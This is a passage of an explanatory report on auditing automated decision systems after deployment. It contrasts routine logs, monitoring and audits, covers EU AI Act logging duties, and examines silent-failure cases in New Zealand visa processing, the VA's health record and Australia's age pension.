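# Auditing automated decisions after deployment: what audits find that routine logs do not

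## Logs, monitoring and audits: what each one is

Auditing automated decisions after deployment means checking whether software correctly decided cases it has already handled. A system is deployed when it starts to handle real cases instead of test data. Government departments, hospitals, insurers and employers use these systems to decide benefit claims, visa applications, patient referrals and job applications, or to choose which cases a member of staff will see. Many of the systems apply fixed rules that programmers wrote. Others use a statistical model trained on past cases, and some newer ones use language models that read the documents and carry out several steps in a row.

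Almost all automated decision systems keep a log, a record that the software writes as it runs. Logs cost little and cover nearly every case, but they come from the same system whose decisions are in question. If the software misreads a form, it usually logs the misreading as fact. An organisation that checks its logs daily can therefore become overconfident about how well its system decides. Audits can catch such errors, though they take longer and cost far more per case.

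### The terms, with an invented claims office

A hypothetical office receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. Software handles each claim first. It approves 70,000 with no human involvement, sends 20,000 to human reviewers, and closes 10,000 as incomplete because its own check found a required document missing. Nobody looks at a closed claim again unless the claimant complains.

The decision workflow is the whole path of a claim from intake to outcome: the automated steps, the hand-offs between queues, and whatever the human reviewers do. It has to cover more than "the model" or "the algorithm" because a claim can go wrong between the software and the reviewer even when both work properly.

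A routine log is the record that the system writes as it handles each case, typically a line with the time, the claim number and the outcome. In monitoring, the office runs checks on those logs, continuously or at short intervals, usually with a threshold that triggers an alert. For example, if the software normally closes about 10% of claims as incomplete but closes 15% one week, someone gets a message.

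An audit examines selected cases or controls against a standard set outside the system. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching errors, such as a supervisor's second signature. Auditors set the limits of the audit, called its scope, beforehand. At the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the scope covers the subject matter, records, period and locations. The standard can be anything that establishes what the right decision would have been, such as a statute, a policy, or the fact of whether a patient had the disease. Auditors have a finding when they conclude that what happened differs from the standard and can support that conclusion with evidence, a cause and an effect.

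### Other definitions in use

Not everyone defines these terms this way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts "any type of measurement" of an AI system after deployment as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. By that definition, an audit is one form of monitoring. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, also describes common terminology in the field as "nascent". Its list of open questions includes one from a workshop attendee who asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

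For the report, the team began with 23 papers, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and expanded the reading list to 87 papers by following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Attendance is slightly unclear because the report lists 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger session, which makes 216, but also gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. These methods make the report a good guide to what practitioners find confusing or difficult, but it does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. It focuses on generative AI, though the team considers the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

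The exercise produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring covers whether its infrastructure gives consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality of outputs and their transparency to people. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers adherence to laws, regulations and directives. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects or, in the report's words, whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

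In the claims office, a broken upload page would be an operational matter, while whether a claim was closed lawfully would be a compliance matter. The workshops and papers contained comparatively little about these two categories. Rao and colleagues add that the difficulties people raised about compliance were mostly about what to look for, and less about how to look for it.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts the six categories with small changes and calls them types of audit. It defines auditing as a continuous statistical check on whether a deployed system violates constraints such as fairness or safety, with an estimate of the uncertainty. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) instead uses "audit" to mean a structured, tamper-evident record of each decision about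 what an AI agent may do. An agent here is software that plans and acts on an organisation's systems on someone's behalf. Tallam insists that such a record is more than logging with a compliance label, because an investigator must be able to reconstruct events from it. This improves on an ordinary log, but tamper-evidence only helps to establish that nobody altered the record afterwards, not that the decision was right.

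A manager told that a system "has full auditing" may have bought a well-protected log, a dashboard of fairness statistics, or the services of a team that tests files against the law. From here on, only the team's work counts as auditing. Tallam's record counts as a routine log, and the continuous checks of Vadlamani and colleagues count as monitoring. A one-off exercise that Rao and colleagues would classify as monitoring counts as an audit if people test particular cases or controls against an outside standard.

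### How a log differs from an audit

Suppose the claims office's log shows that a claim was closed on 3 March because the medical certificate was missing. Suppose also that the certificate was in the file as a second attachment, and the software had read only the first. The log entry accurately records what the software did, even though the closure was wrong. Nobody will discover the mistake by studying the log more carefully, because it happened before the software wrote the entry. An auditor who opens the file will see the certificate within a minute or so.

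So a log shows what a system did, by the system's own account, and an audit tests whether that was right.

| | Routine log | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the evidence | The system itself | Auditors, working from source documents and other outside evidence |
| Cases covered | Every case that reached the logging step | A selection |
| Arrival | At once | Weeks or months after the decision |
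| Yardstick | None in the log itself; monitoring adds baselines and thresholds | Law, policy or fact |
| Cost per case | Close to nothing | Staff time, often a good deal of it |

Public auditors have rules about the source of evidence. American government auditors work under GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. Its latest revision applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit examines how well a programme works rather than whether its accounts are in order. GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book's text on evidence, generally ranks an auditor's own inspection above indirect evidence, original documents above copies, and evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party above evidence from the audited body's management.

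A routine log ranks low on that scale because the audited body produces it and because it usually contains what the software read from a document rather than the document itself. Auditors may still use it, since GAO counts database extracts as documentary evidence. But even when auditors extract the data themselves, the log is not independent evidence, and they have to assess whether the data are complete and accurate enough for the purpose.

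GAO treats evidence as valid to the extent that it represents what it purports to represent, and warns that a large volume of evidence cannot make up for a lack of validity. The office's 10,000 log lines marked "incomplete" are excellent evidence that the software closed 10,000 claims, but weak evidence that those claims were incomplete.

Auditors can come from inside the organisation. Vadlamani and colleagues list internal teams, trusted third parties, regulators, outside researchers and ordinary users as possible auditors. Internal teams typically have the deepest access, while outside researchers often see only a system's inputs and outputs. An internal team can do a proper audit if it judges the system against the law rather than the software's specification, but people may not believe the result. One attendee at the NIST workshops asked how people can trust internal compliance monitoring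 when there are so many compliance failures.

Logs cover more cases than audits do. A fault that affects 20 claims in 100,000 will leave 20 lines in the log, while an audit of a few hundred claims may well miss all of them. But a log includes only the cases that reached the logging step. If the upload page lost a claim before the software registered it, the log will have no line for that claim.

Logs also arrive at once, and monitoring can raise an alarm within the hour, so both can quickly answer questions like "how many claims did the software close today?" Checking whether the closures were right is mostly slower, because someone first has to establish the right answers. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that, after deployment, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the claims office they might come from appeals, months later, and only from the claimants who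 appealed. Audits are therefore slow partly because it takes time to find out which decisions were right.

The yardstick is, I think it fair to say of most systems, the point that people overlook.

Monitoring compares the log with a baseline, usually one drawn from the system's own past. Workshop attendees asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review when performance moves away from that baseline. This works well for sudden changes. But if the software has wrongly closed claims at the same rate since its first day, the share of closures stays at 10% and no review is triggered. An auditor can still find the error by checking the closures against the benefit rules.

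In the NIST report, attendees spoke of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", and of higher costs where a human has to take part, but the report gives no cost per case. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer needs 45 minutes to decide a claim afresh from its documents. Reviewing all 100,000 claims would take 75,000 hours, or about 50 people working 1,500 hours a year each, so the software would save little or no work. An audit of 400 claims would take 300 hours, which two people could finish in five weeks, each working 30 hours a week.

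### The four parts of a finding

An auditor who finds the missed certificate does not yet have a finding in the full sense. IDI's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), a guide for national audit offices from the INTOSAI Development Initiative, describes a finding as "what is" compared with "what should be", and breaks it down into four elements, each with a plain question. Auditors call the first element "criteria"; "standard" means the same thing here. For the claims office, the four might read as follows:

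- Standard (what should be?): The office may close a claim as incomplete only if a required document is missing from the file.
- Condition (what is?): Of 200 closed claims that the auditors examined, 18 had every required document in the file.
- Cause (why is there a difference?): The software reads only the first attachment in each upload, and these 18 claimants had sent their medical certificate as the second.
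- Effect (what are the consequences?): The 18 claimants received no decision on their claims, and 11 of them had still not applied again when the auditors contacted them.

The handbook's example is a country with 0.37 psychiatric inpatient beds per thousand inhabitants, against a need of 0.43 that the handbook attributes to the World Health Organization. The standard comes from outside the health system under audit, as it should.

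An audit's conclusions depend heavily on the standard it uses, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. American courts have used this tool to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool treated Black defendants unfairly because its false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated as risky) differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides relied on the same underlying data, and more data of the same kind would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about which standard of fairness the tool should meet.

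Auditors also need evidence for the cause. GAO suggests that they consider whether they have a convincing argument that the stated cause is the key factor behind the difference, and it lists poorly designed policies, inconsistent implementation and factors beyond management's control as common possibilities. The claims office could repair the fault if the auditors reported that "the software reads only the first attachment", but it could do little with "the software made an error", even though that is also true. The more specific cause also shows that the fault may affect claims the auditors never opened, namely any with a second attachment.

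Not every audit needs all four elements. GAO accepts the condition alone if the objective is only to establish the current state, and IDI allows a report with several connected findings to cover the four elements as a whole. An office that wants to know how often its software closes claims wrongly could stop after finding that 18 in 200 were closed wrongly, but it would not yet know what to fix or how the errors had affected the claimants.

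A routine log can supply only part of an audit finding. It can show some of the condition, such as that the software closed a claim and on what date. It may help explain the cause if it records which version of the software was running. The standard has to come from the benefit rules, and the effect on people waiting for a decision mostly happens after the last log entry.

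## What routine logs record and which failures they show

The claims office's log line for the wrongly closed claim holds a claim number, a date and an outcome. An auditor with only that line would have almost nothing to work from. How useful a log is depends on which fields the office chose to record when it set up the system, and the office can rarely fill in missing fields later.

### What a usable decision record holds

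A decision record that people can use months later needs about seven fields. Here they are for the claim with the unread medical certificate.

| Field | Entry for this claim | What it lets someone reconstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case identifier | Claim 48213 | Whose claim it was, and every other entry about it |
| Inputs | Application form, one attachment | The information the software used |
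| Model and rule version | Document reader 4.2, benefit rules of 1 January | Which software and rules produced the outcome, and which other claims went through them |
| Output | "Medical certificate missing" | The software's conclusion |
| Route taken | Intake, document check, closure | The steps the claim went through, and by comparison the steps it skipped |
| Human action | None | Whether anyone confirmed or changed the outcome |
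| Timestamps | Received 2 March, 16:40; closed 3 March, 02:14 | The order of events and the time each took |

The version field saves a great deal of work once somebody finds a fault. If the office learns that reader 4.2 introduced the attachment problem, it can list every claim that 4.2 closed. Without the field, it would have to reopen every claim closed when 4.2 might have been running.

The office can record inputs by storing either the values the software extracted or a link to the original document. Extracted values take less space and are easier to search. But an auditor needs the original, because finding a misreading requires comparing it with the extracted values.

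Staff often fill in the human action field themselves, knowing that someone may check it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, cites research on organisations that keep records for accountability. Most respondents who noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries.

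### What recent research asks of logs

Researchers who design logs for audits mostly want them to cover more than individual decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When a complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which model version was live in that channel, which standing instructions and settings it had, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved the release. The researchers propose a single trail that records approvals and waivers alongside technical events, from the choice of a model to its daily operation. They have published working software for this, but their case for it rests on invented scenarios. It shows that such a trail is feasible, but not yet that it improves investigations.

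*Record Sufficiency* summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records suit each stage. If a claims office's software reads only one attachment per claim, the office's decision log will not record why, but a commissioning record might show that the office bought the software when its claim form accepted only one.

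Some laws also require reasons for decisions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) argues that American lenders, which are subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, must keep records that allow someone to reconstruct the principal reasons for a credit outcome in a form that a consumer can receive. The figures that engineers collect to keep a system running do not provide this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of AI agents log rejected plans too (see the section on agents).

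In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) looked at more than 25 existing log formats and found none that joined four kinds of information: what the model computed, which rules applied, how data passed between systems, and who had authority over the decision. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine. It records the input, the result and the policy version, but has no place for a human override or for details of a model's output.

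*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) presents Solozobov's own format, which has six groups of fields covering the context of the decision, its logic, the boundaries between systems, quality indicators, human overrides, and time. Because full records are expensive, the format has three tiers, from a light record of required fields to a complete one for high-stakes decisions. Solozobov, an independent researcher, compared his design with its rivals himself and estimated its running costs from published benchmarks without putting it into service. The paper's survey of formats is probably more valuable than its claim that the new one solves the problem.

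I worry about who assigns the tiers. A claims office could easily treat "closed as incomplete" as a low-stakes administrative outcome and keep only the light record, even though these are the claims no human sees.

Actual practice seems to lag far behind these proposals. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 5,733 uses of tools for privacy, fairness, explanation and security. Privacy tools made up 89.3% of these uses and fairness tools 2.1%, and the developers generally did not log the measures these tools produce. Shared code is an imperfect guide to what a government department runs, and only 22 practitioners, 0.8% of those approached, answered the team's survey. An office can also calculate some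 fairness measures it did not log, if its log holds the outcomes and it can lawfully find out each person's group.

### The checks that run on logs

Monitoring turns log entries into warnings. Four checks are common, and they differ in both speed and the faults they catch.

Alerts on errors or latency, the time the software takes per case, reveal failures fastest. If the document reader crashes or a database stops responding, claims fail or pile up, and an engineer can know within minutes. The software can detect that it did not finish a case, but not that it finished one incorrectly. For example, a document reader that skips the second attachment reports no error and may even run slightly faster.

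Reconciliation compares the number of cases that leave one step with the number that arrive at the next. Suppose 400 claims come in on Monday, and by evening the software has approved 280, sent 79 to reviewers and closed 40. That makes 399, so one claim is missing, and the office can learn of it the same day, or whenever a batch should have cleared. Matching individual claim numbers is better than matching totals, because one lost claim and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals. The intake figure should also come from somewhere other than the claims software, such as the web server that receives the uploads. Otherwise a claim that vanishes before registration is missing from both counts. Reconciliation does not help if a claim arrives in the wrong queue, as happened in cases the next section describes.

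An override rate is the share of the software's outputs that human reviewers replace. Suppose the software attaches a recommendation to each of the 20,000 claims that go to reviewers in a year, about 385 a week, and reviewers normally reject 8% of the recommendations, or around 31 a week. If a bad update doubles the rate to 16%, overrides rise to about 62 a week, and the office can see the change within the week. If the rate creeps up to 10%, the office will need about a month of figures to tell the change from chance.

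A high override rate is useful evidence because it shows that reviewers with the file in front of them often disagreed with the software. A low rate is ambiguous, since the software may be good or the reviewers may be clicking "accept" to get through the queue. The rate also covers only claims that a human sees, so in the claims office it excludes the 70,000 automatic approvals and the 10,000 closures, which together make up 80% of claims.

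The remaining check looks for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the mix of outcomes or inputs. It can detect a faulty update, a new form that the software misreads, or a change in who is applying. It detects a large change within days if the office handles many cases, but a small one much later or never.

All four checks need someone to act on their results. One attendee at the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues held complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

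### A drift calculation

The population stability index, long used in credit scoring, is a common measure of drift. It is the sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all outcomes, where *e* is an outcome's old share and *a* is its new share. The index is zero if no share has changed and rises as the old and new shares diverge. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as no significant change.

Suppose the claims office's shares move from 70/20/10 to 68/19/13 per cent.

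| Outcome | Old share *e* | New share *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.029 | 0.0006 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.051 | 0.0005 |
| Closed as incomplete | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.262 | 0.0079 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.0090 |

The index is about 0.009, less than a tenth of the usual alert level of 0.1. Yet over a year the software would close 13,000 claims instead of 10,000, leaving 3,000 more people without a decision. If the other two outcomes shrank in proportion, the index would not reach 0.1 until the closed share rose to about 21%, or 11,000 extra closures a year.

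The index is still useful to a lender who wants to know whether this year's applicants resemble the people on whom it built its model, because it measures how far a whole distribution has moved. The claims office has a narrower question, which an alert on the closed share answers better. At roughly 1,900 claims a week, chance alone would seldom push that share outside 8.6% to 11.4%, so an alert set at those limits would probably catch a share of 13% in the first week. It would also give a false alarm about one week in twenty, or more often if claims are seasonal, as they usually are.

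Even the better alert cannot show whether the extra closures are wrong, since more claimants may have left out a document. It also misses errors that offset each other. If the software closes 3,000 claims that it should have approved and approves 3,000 that it should have closed, the shares do not change and the index is zero.

### Four limits of logs

**Logs do not record what the correct decision would have been.** The output field holds only the software's conclusion. A confidence score is not an independent check, because the software calculates it from the same reading of the file. One format in Solozobov's survey, from a system that controls AI agents, can establish that an action was authorised but cannot guarantee that the intention behind it was correct. The claims office could add appeal results to its log, but those come from outside the system.

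**Logs are built on the same assumptions as the system.** The document reader's designers assumed that an upload contains one attachment, so the log has an entry for only one, and every field in the table above is consistent with a properly closed claim. Anything the office calculates from the log, such as a weekly chart of claims with missing documents, depends on that assumption too.

**Logs leave out events that nobody recorded.** Besides claims lost before registration, the log omits a claimant's phone call explaining that the certificate is in the file, unless the person who answers makes a note of it. Skipped steps are harder to identify, because a missing line might mean that the step did not happen or that the software did not log it, so the entry "Human action: none" is more useful than a blank.

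Logs are often scattered. In the bank that Ojewale and colleagues imagine, the evidence is spread across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. Evidence is even harder to gather when an outside supplier holds some of it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that parses CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters. When the system relies on another company's language model, the firm that builds it may not get the technical information it needs to show legal compliance, and the employer who uses it then struggles to oversee it. Attendees at the NIST workshops had a similar complaint about outside applications: "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data."

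*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) treats logs as only one kind of audit evidence, alongside test results, monitoring outputs, analyses and documentation. The paper draws 43 requirements for audits of robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) from 74 studies. The researchers asked 128 practitioners to rate these requirements, and about 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains.

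Spending money on better logs should reduce the problems of missing events and scattered records. The office can give each claim one identifier that every supplier has to use, write an entry when a step starts as well as when it ends, and require access to suppliers' logs in its contracts. However, activity logs can contain personal data that an organisation may not lawfully share without consent, as Rao and colleagues note, and a log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with a person's legal right to have data erased.

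Better logging helps much less with missing correct answers and with assumptions that the log shares with the software. The best counterexample I can think of is an extra field, "attachments received: 2; attachments read: 1", which would have exposed the fault on the first day. But extra fields catch faults that designers foresee, and a team that suspected the software might leave attachments unread would more likely have fixed the reader than added the field. Software that could reliably log the correct answer could have used it to decide the claim.

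### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and migration. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it, such as a claims office that buys its software. Fixed-rule software may fall outside the Act altogether, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. This exclusion is not clear-cut, since a 2026 amendment gives certification bodies a category code for expert and knowledge-based systems.

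Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording of the three main articles.

- Article 12 requires that high-risk systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring.
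- Article 19 obliges providers to keep these logs, so far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, again for logs under their control.

Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the retention period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. None of the three articles contains the word "tamper-resistant" or an equivalent, although Solozobov describes the duty as keeping tamper-resistant logs.

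Article 12 specifies a log's contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Such a system's log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act sets no minimum contents for the other uses on its main high-risk list. An office could leave the rule version or the route out of its log without breaching any explicit list, although it might find it hard to argue that the log serves the purposes in Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but be no use as evidence that a person could have overseen the decision, as Article 14 requires.

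Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an audit. If the claims office keeps its logs for only the minimum period and its auditors sample the past year's claims each January, the office will already have deleted the logs for January to June. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably require a benefits office to keep them longer, at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

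Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model, tool or service used in the system, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Article 21 lets authorities demand the logs that a provider controls. These rules address scattered records more directly than anything in Article 12.

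The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

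Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. So a public claims office that installs a high-risk system in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for almost four years before the AI Act required it to keep a log.

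## How cases go to the wrong place without an alarm

Suppose the claims office's software sends 1,000 claims to the wrong place in one year. It closes 500 as incomplete that it should have sent to a reviewer, and it sends reviewers 500 that it should have closed because they lack a document. These errors cancel out in the office's totals for the year. Every claim has a valid status, and a reconciliation by claim number shows each one in exactly one place.

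Reviewers more or less correct half of these errors, because a reviewer who opens an incomplete claim will notice the missing document and ask for it. These claims make up 2.5% of the 20,000 that reviewers see in a year, so they may raise the override rate slightly, though the office will notice only if the fault is new. The 500 wrongly closed claims don't show up in the override rate because no reviewer sees them.

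A silent failure is an error that raises no alert and leaves a record that looks like normal completion. Silent misrouting is a silent failure in which a case goes to the wrong queue, skips a required step, or closes when it should stay open.

Public bodies have documented at least four ways software can fail without raising an alarm. It can skip a required step, fail to pass a case on, miscalculate a figure that staff trust, or apply a rule to the wrong unit, such as a family instead of a person. As far as the published accounts show, the systems in the four cases below all ran on fixed rules. The same kinds of failure apply fairly well to learned models, which also depend on other software to give them the right record and send their output to the right place.

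### A required step is skipped: New Zealand's visa platform

Immigration New Zealand processes several kinds of visa on a platform called ADEPT, which began with visitor visas on 31 January 2022, according to PwC's *ADEPT System Design Assessment*. An application passes through automated steps and points where an immigration officer has to act. The Otago Daily Times reported that the law already allowed automated decisions, but the agency had not used that power. The agency had also said its systems were about two years away from having the data and testing needed for good end-to-end automation. Some months later, it found that ADEPT had already approved a visitor visa without any manual assessment.

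A search of past applications turned up 32 such visas over the previous three years. The agency also found that 23 job checks, in which it vets the job an employer wants to offer a migrant, had skipped manual assessment between February and November 2022.

The cause was a technical fault that sometimes let the same automated process run more than once on one application. In a simplified version, the process moves an application forward one stage each time it finishes. The first run takes the application from the automated checks to the officer, and a second run takes it past the officer towards approval.

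Each run finishes normally, so there is no error to log, and the visa application ends with the same status as one that was properly approved. An automatic approval may not have looked odd to staff who handled job checks. *Pre-decision immigration risk management approach to the Job Check gateway*, a paper from MBIE, the ministry that runs the agency, refers to a memo on automating job-check approvals that a senior official agreed to in June 2022.

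The agency could still have caught this fault from its logs, probably more easily than the organisations in the other three cases could have caught theirs. An officer was required to assess each application, so the agency could have listed every approval that had no completed assessment before it. It found 32 old cases once it knew what to look for, which suggests that its records held the necessary fields.

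Random quality checks were a weaker safeguard. MBIE's *Automating approvals of work visa applications* (2022) set them at a random 2% of work-visa activities, as for visitor visas. If the agency drew 2% of all approved visitor visas throughout, it had about a 52% chance (0.98³²) of missing all 32. If it drew the 2% from officers' completed assessments, it was certain to miss them, because no officer had completed an assessment for these visas.

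Technical advisers later reviewed all 32 applications. Twenty of the visa holders had travelled to New Zealand, with no adverse outcome on record. The advisers found high risk factors in six applications, which the agency reopened for full assessment, and one of these ended with a recommendation to decline. An officer would probably have approved most of the applications anyway, but nobody could know that until someone had done the missing work, and the repair took two months.

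Staff also found that the system had failed to ask 364 applicants for parent and grandparent visas whether they had lived in a country with a high incidence of tuberculosis since their last clear chest X-ray. The agency had granted visas to 295 of them. A log would have shown nothing wrong with these applications, since the applicants had answered every question on the screen.

Faults that block people are discovered much faster than faults that let applications skip manual assessment, because someone who receives a visa without one has no reason to ring the helpline. When an update on 23 August stopped some tourists from submitting their applications, the agency had a permanent fix in place by 26 August.

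### A hand-off is dropped: the veterans' "unknown queue"

In October 2020 a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to use a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. Clinicians use the record to order scans, tests and appointments, and the software is supposed to send each order to the department that will carry it out.

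The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) investigated orders that the software could not deliver. Its report, *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), traces the fault to a drop-down list. Clinicians had to choose a location for each order, and the list included locations that the supplier had not matched to that type of order. If a clinician picked one of these, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as successful, and put it in a store called the unknown queue. The right clinic never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

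The old system alerted the clinician to an invalid order and refused the signature. The new system sent invalid orders to a queue, a deliberate feature that all the supplier's customers had. VA OIG concluded that the queue worked as intended, so an alert for software errors could not have flagged these orders.

Some patients exposed the fault by asking about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A technician reported lost orders on 28 October, four days after the launch, and the supplier's service desk found over 2,000 of them the next day.

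The problem continued after its early discovery, and by June 2021 the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. The supplier removed the unmatched locations only in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. Until March 2022 the hospital had no way to list the queued orders on its own, so it relied on a daily report from one of the supplier's employees. Staff then had to cancel and re-enter each order.

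Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. The department's Deputy Secretary objected to counting the radiology orders, which he did not regard as unfilled. Radiology staff with the right level of access could find unprocessed orders in a "virtual room", but VA OIG kept them in the count because staff had to deal with every one. Even without the radiology orders, about 2,500 requests for appointments, heart tracings and referrals were not delivered until someone re-entered them.

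The department's health service reviewed 1,286 orders and found 149 cases of harm to patients: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran had a plan to harm himself and rang a crisis line from a park, and a hospital admitted him. VA OIG used the health service's data without independently verifying them. Reviewing and repairing the orders took about 1,050 staff hours, or about 49 minutes per order.

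The Deputy Secretary blamed most unfilled orders on human error, such as data entry mistakes. VA OIG rejected this because the software had offered clinicians the invalid choices and then confirmed them. VA OIG's argument is stronger, since a clinician who sees a success message has no reason to look for a mistake.

The hospital could have caught this from its logs by comparing each order's intended destination with the place where it arrived, or by raising an alert whenever an order sat in a queue that had no owner. Reconciling totals would not have been enough, because every order was in some queue. The alert is particularly useful because the hospital would not have needed to know why orders were going to the wrong place. It would have needed to know that the queue existed, however, and VA OIG found no evidence that the supplier had given the department usable information about it before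 the launch.

In June 2022 the director of the records programme told VA OIG that the work on the queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. VA OIG had run the report that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centres.

VA OIG closed both of its recommendations. In September 2022 it closed the one to review the supplier's failure to inform the department, marking it as not implemented. In February 2023 it closed the other, to evaluate the queue and the department's countermeasures, marking it as implemented. Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that in late 2022 the department warned more than 70,000 veterans that flaws in the new system might have delayed their treatment. They also describe another failed hand-off, at a clinic in the Columbus area, where the system left a man who had missed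 an appointment off the list that would have prompted staff to check on him, and he later died.

The department had the system running at 19 sites by November 2026. In MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), the department's current Deputy Secretary says it now monitors order queues more closely and has had no critical patient safety issues at the 2026 launches. Given what happened in June 2022, it would be worth having someone outside the programme count the queue again.

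### A wrong calculation is trusted: Australia's age pension

Services Australia, a government agency, pays an age pension to 2.67 million people. It calculates each person's rate from their income and assets, using a computer system that is more than 40 years old. In June 2010 the agency released an update that automatically moved some people from other benefits to the age pension. For some of them, the system left their superannuation (retirement savings) out of the means test, even though the agency already held the details. The update probably introduced this fault, which could lead the agency to pay people too much.

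This error sent no cases to the wrong queue, but it shows how long a failure can go unnoticed when every case reaches the right one.

In a January 2026 report on the pension, the Australian National Audit Office dates the first known incident to May 2019. The agency released a fix that December and considered the matter resolved. More cases came up in April 2021, May 2021 and April 2022, and a second fix in December 2022 worked. The error lasted about twelve and a half years from the update to the working fix, though iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* describes it as unresolved for a decade.

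The agency identified 175,032 affected pensioners. It waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million, an average of about A$750. Most of the pensioners apparently received the right amount anyway, perhaps because their savings were too small to change their rate.

The log of one of these transfers would have shown that the transfer was completed and that the pension rate was correct for the recorded assets. Without the person's earlier benefit record, nobody could tell whether a superannuation balance had been left out or the person had none.

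The overpayments were also too small to stand out in the totals. They averaged about A$1.6 million a year over the whole period, while the agency estimated all incorrect age pension payments in 2023–24 at A$1.79 billion, plus or minus about A$265 million.

More surprisingly, the agency's regular reviews from 2010 to 2022 did not find these overpayments either. Under its Payment Accuracy Review Program, the agency examines the income, assets and relationship status of a sample of recipients and reassesses what it should have paid them.

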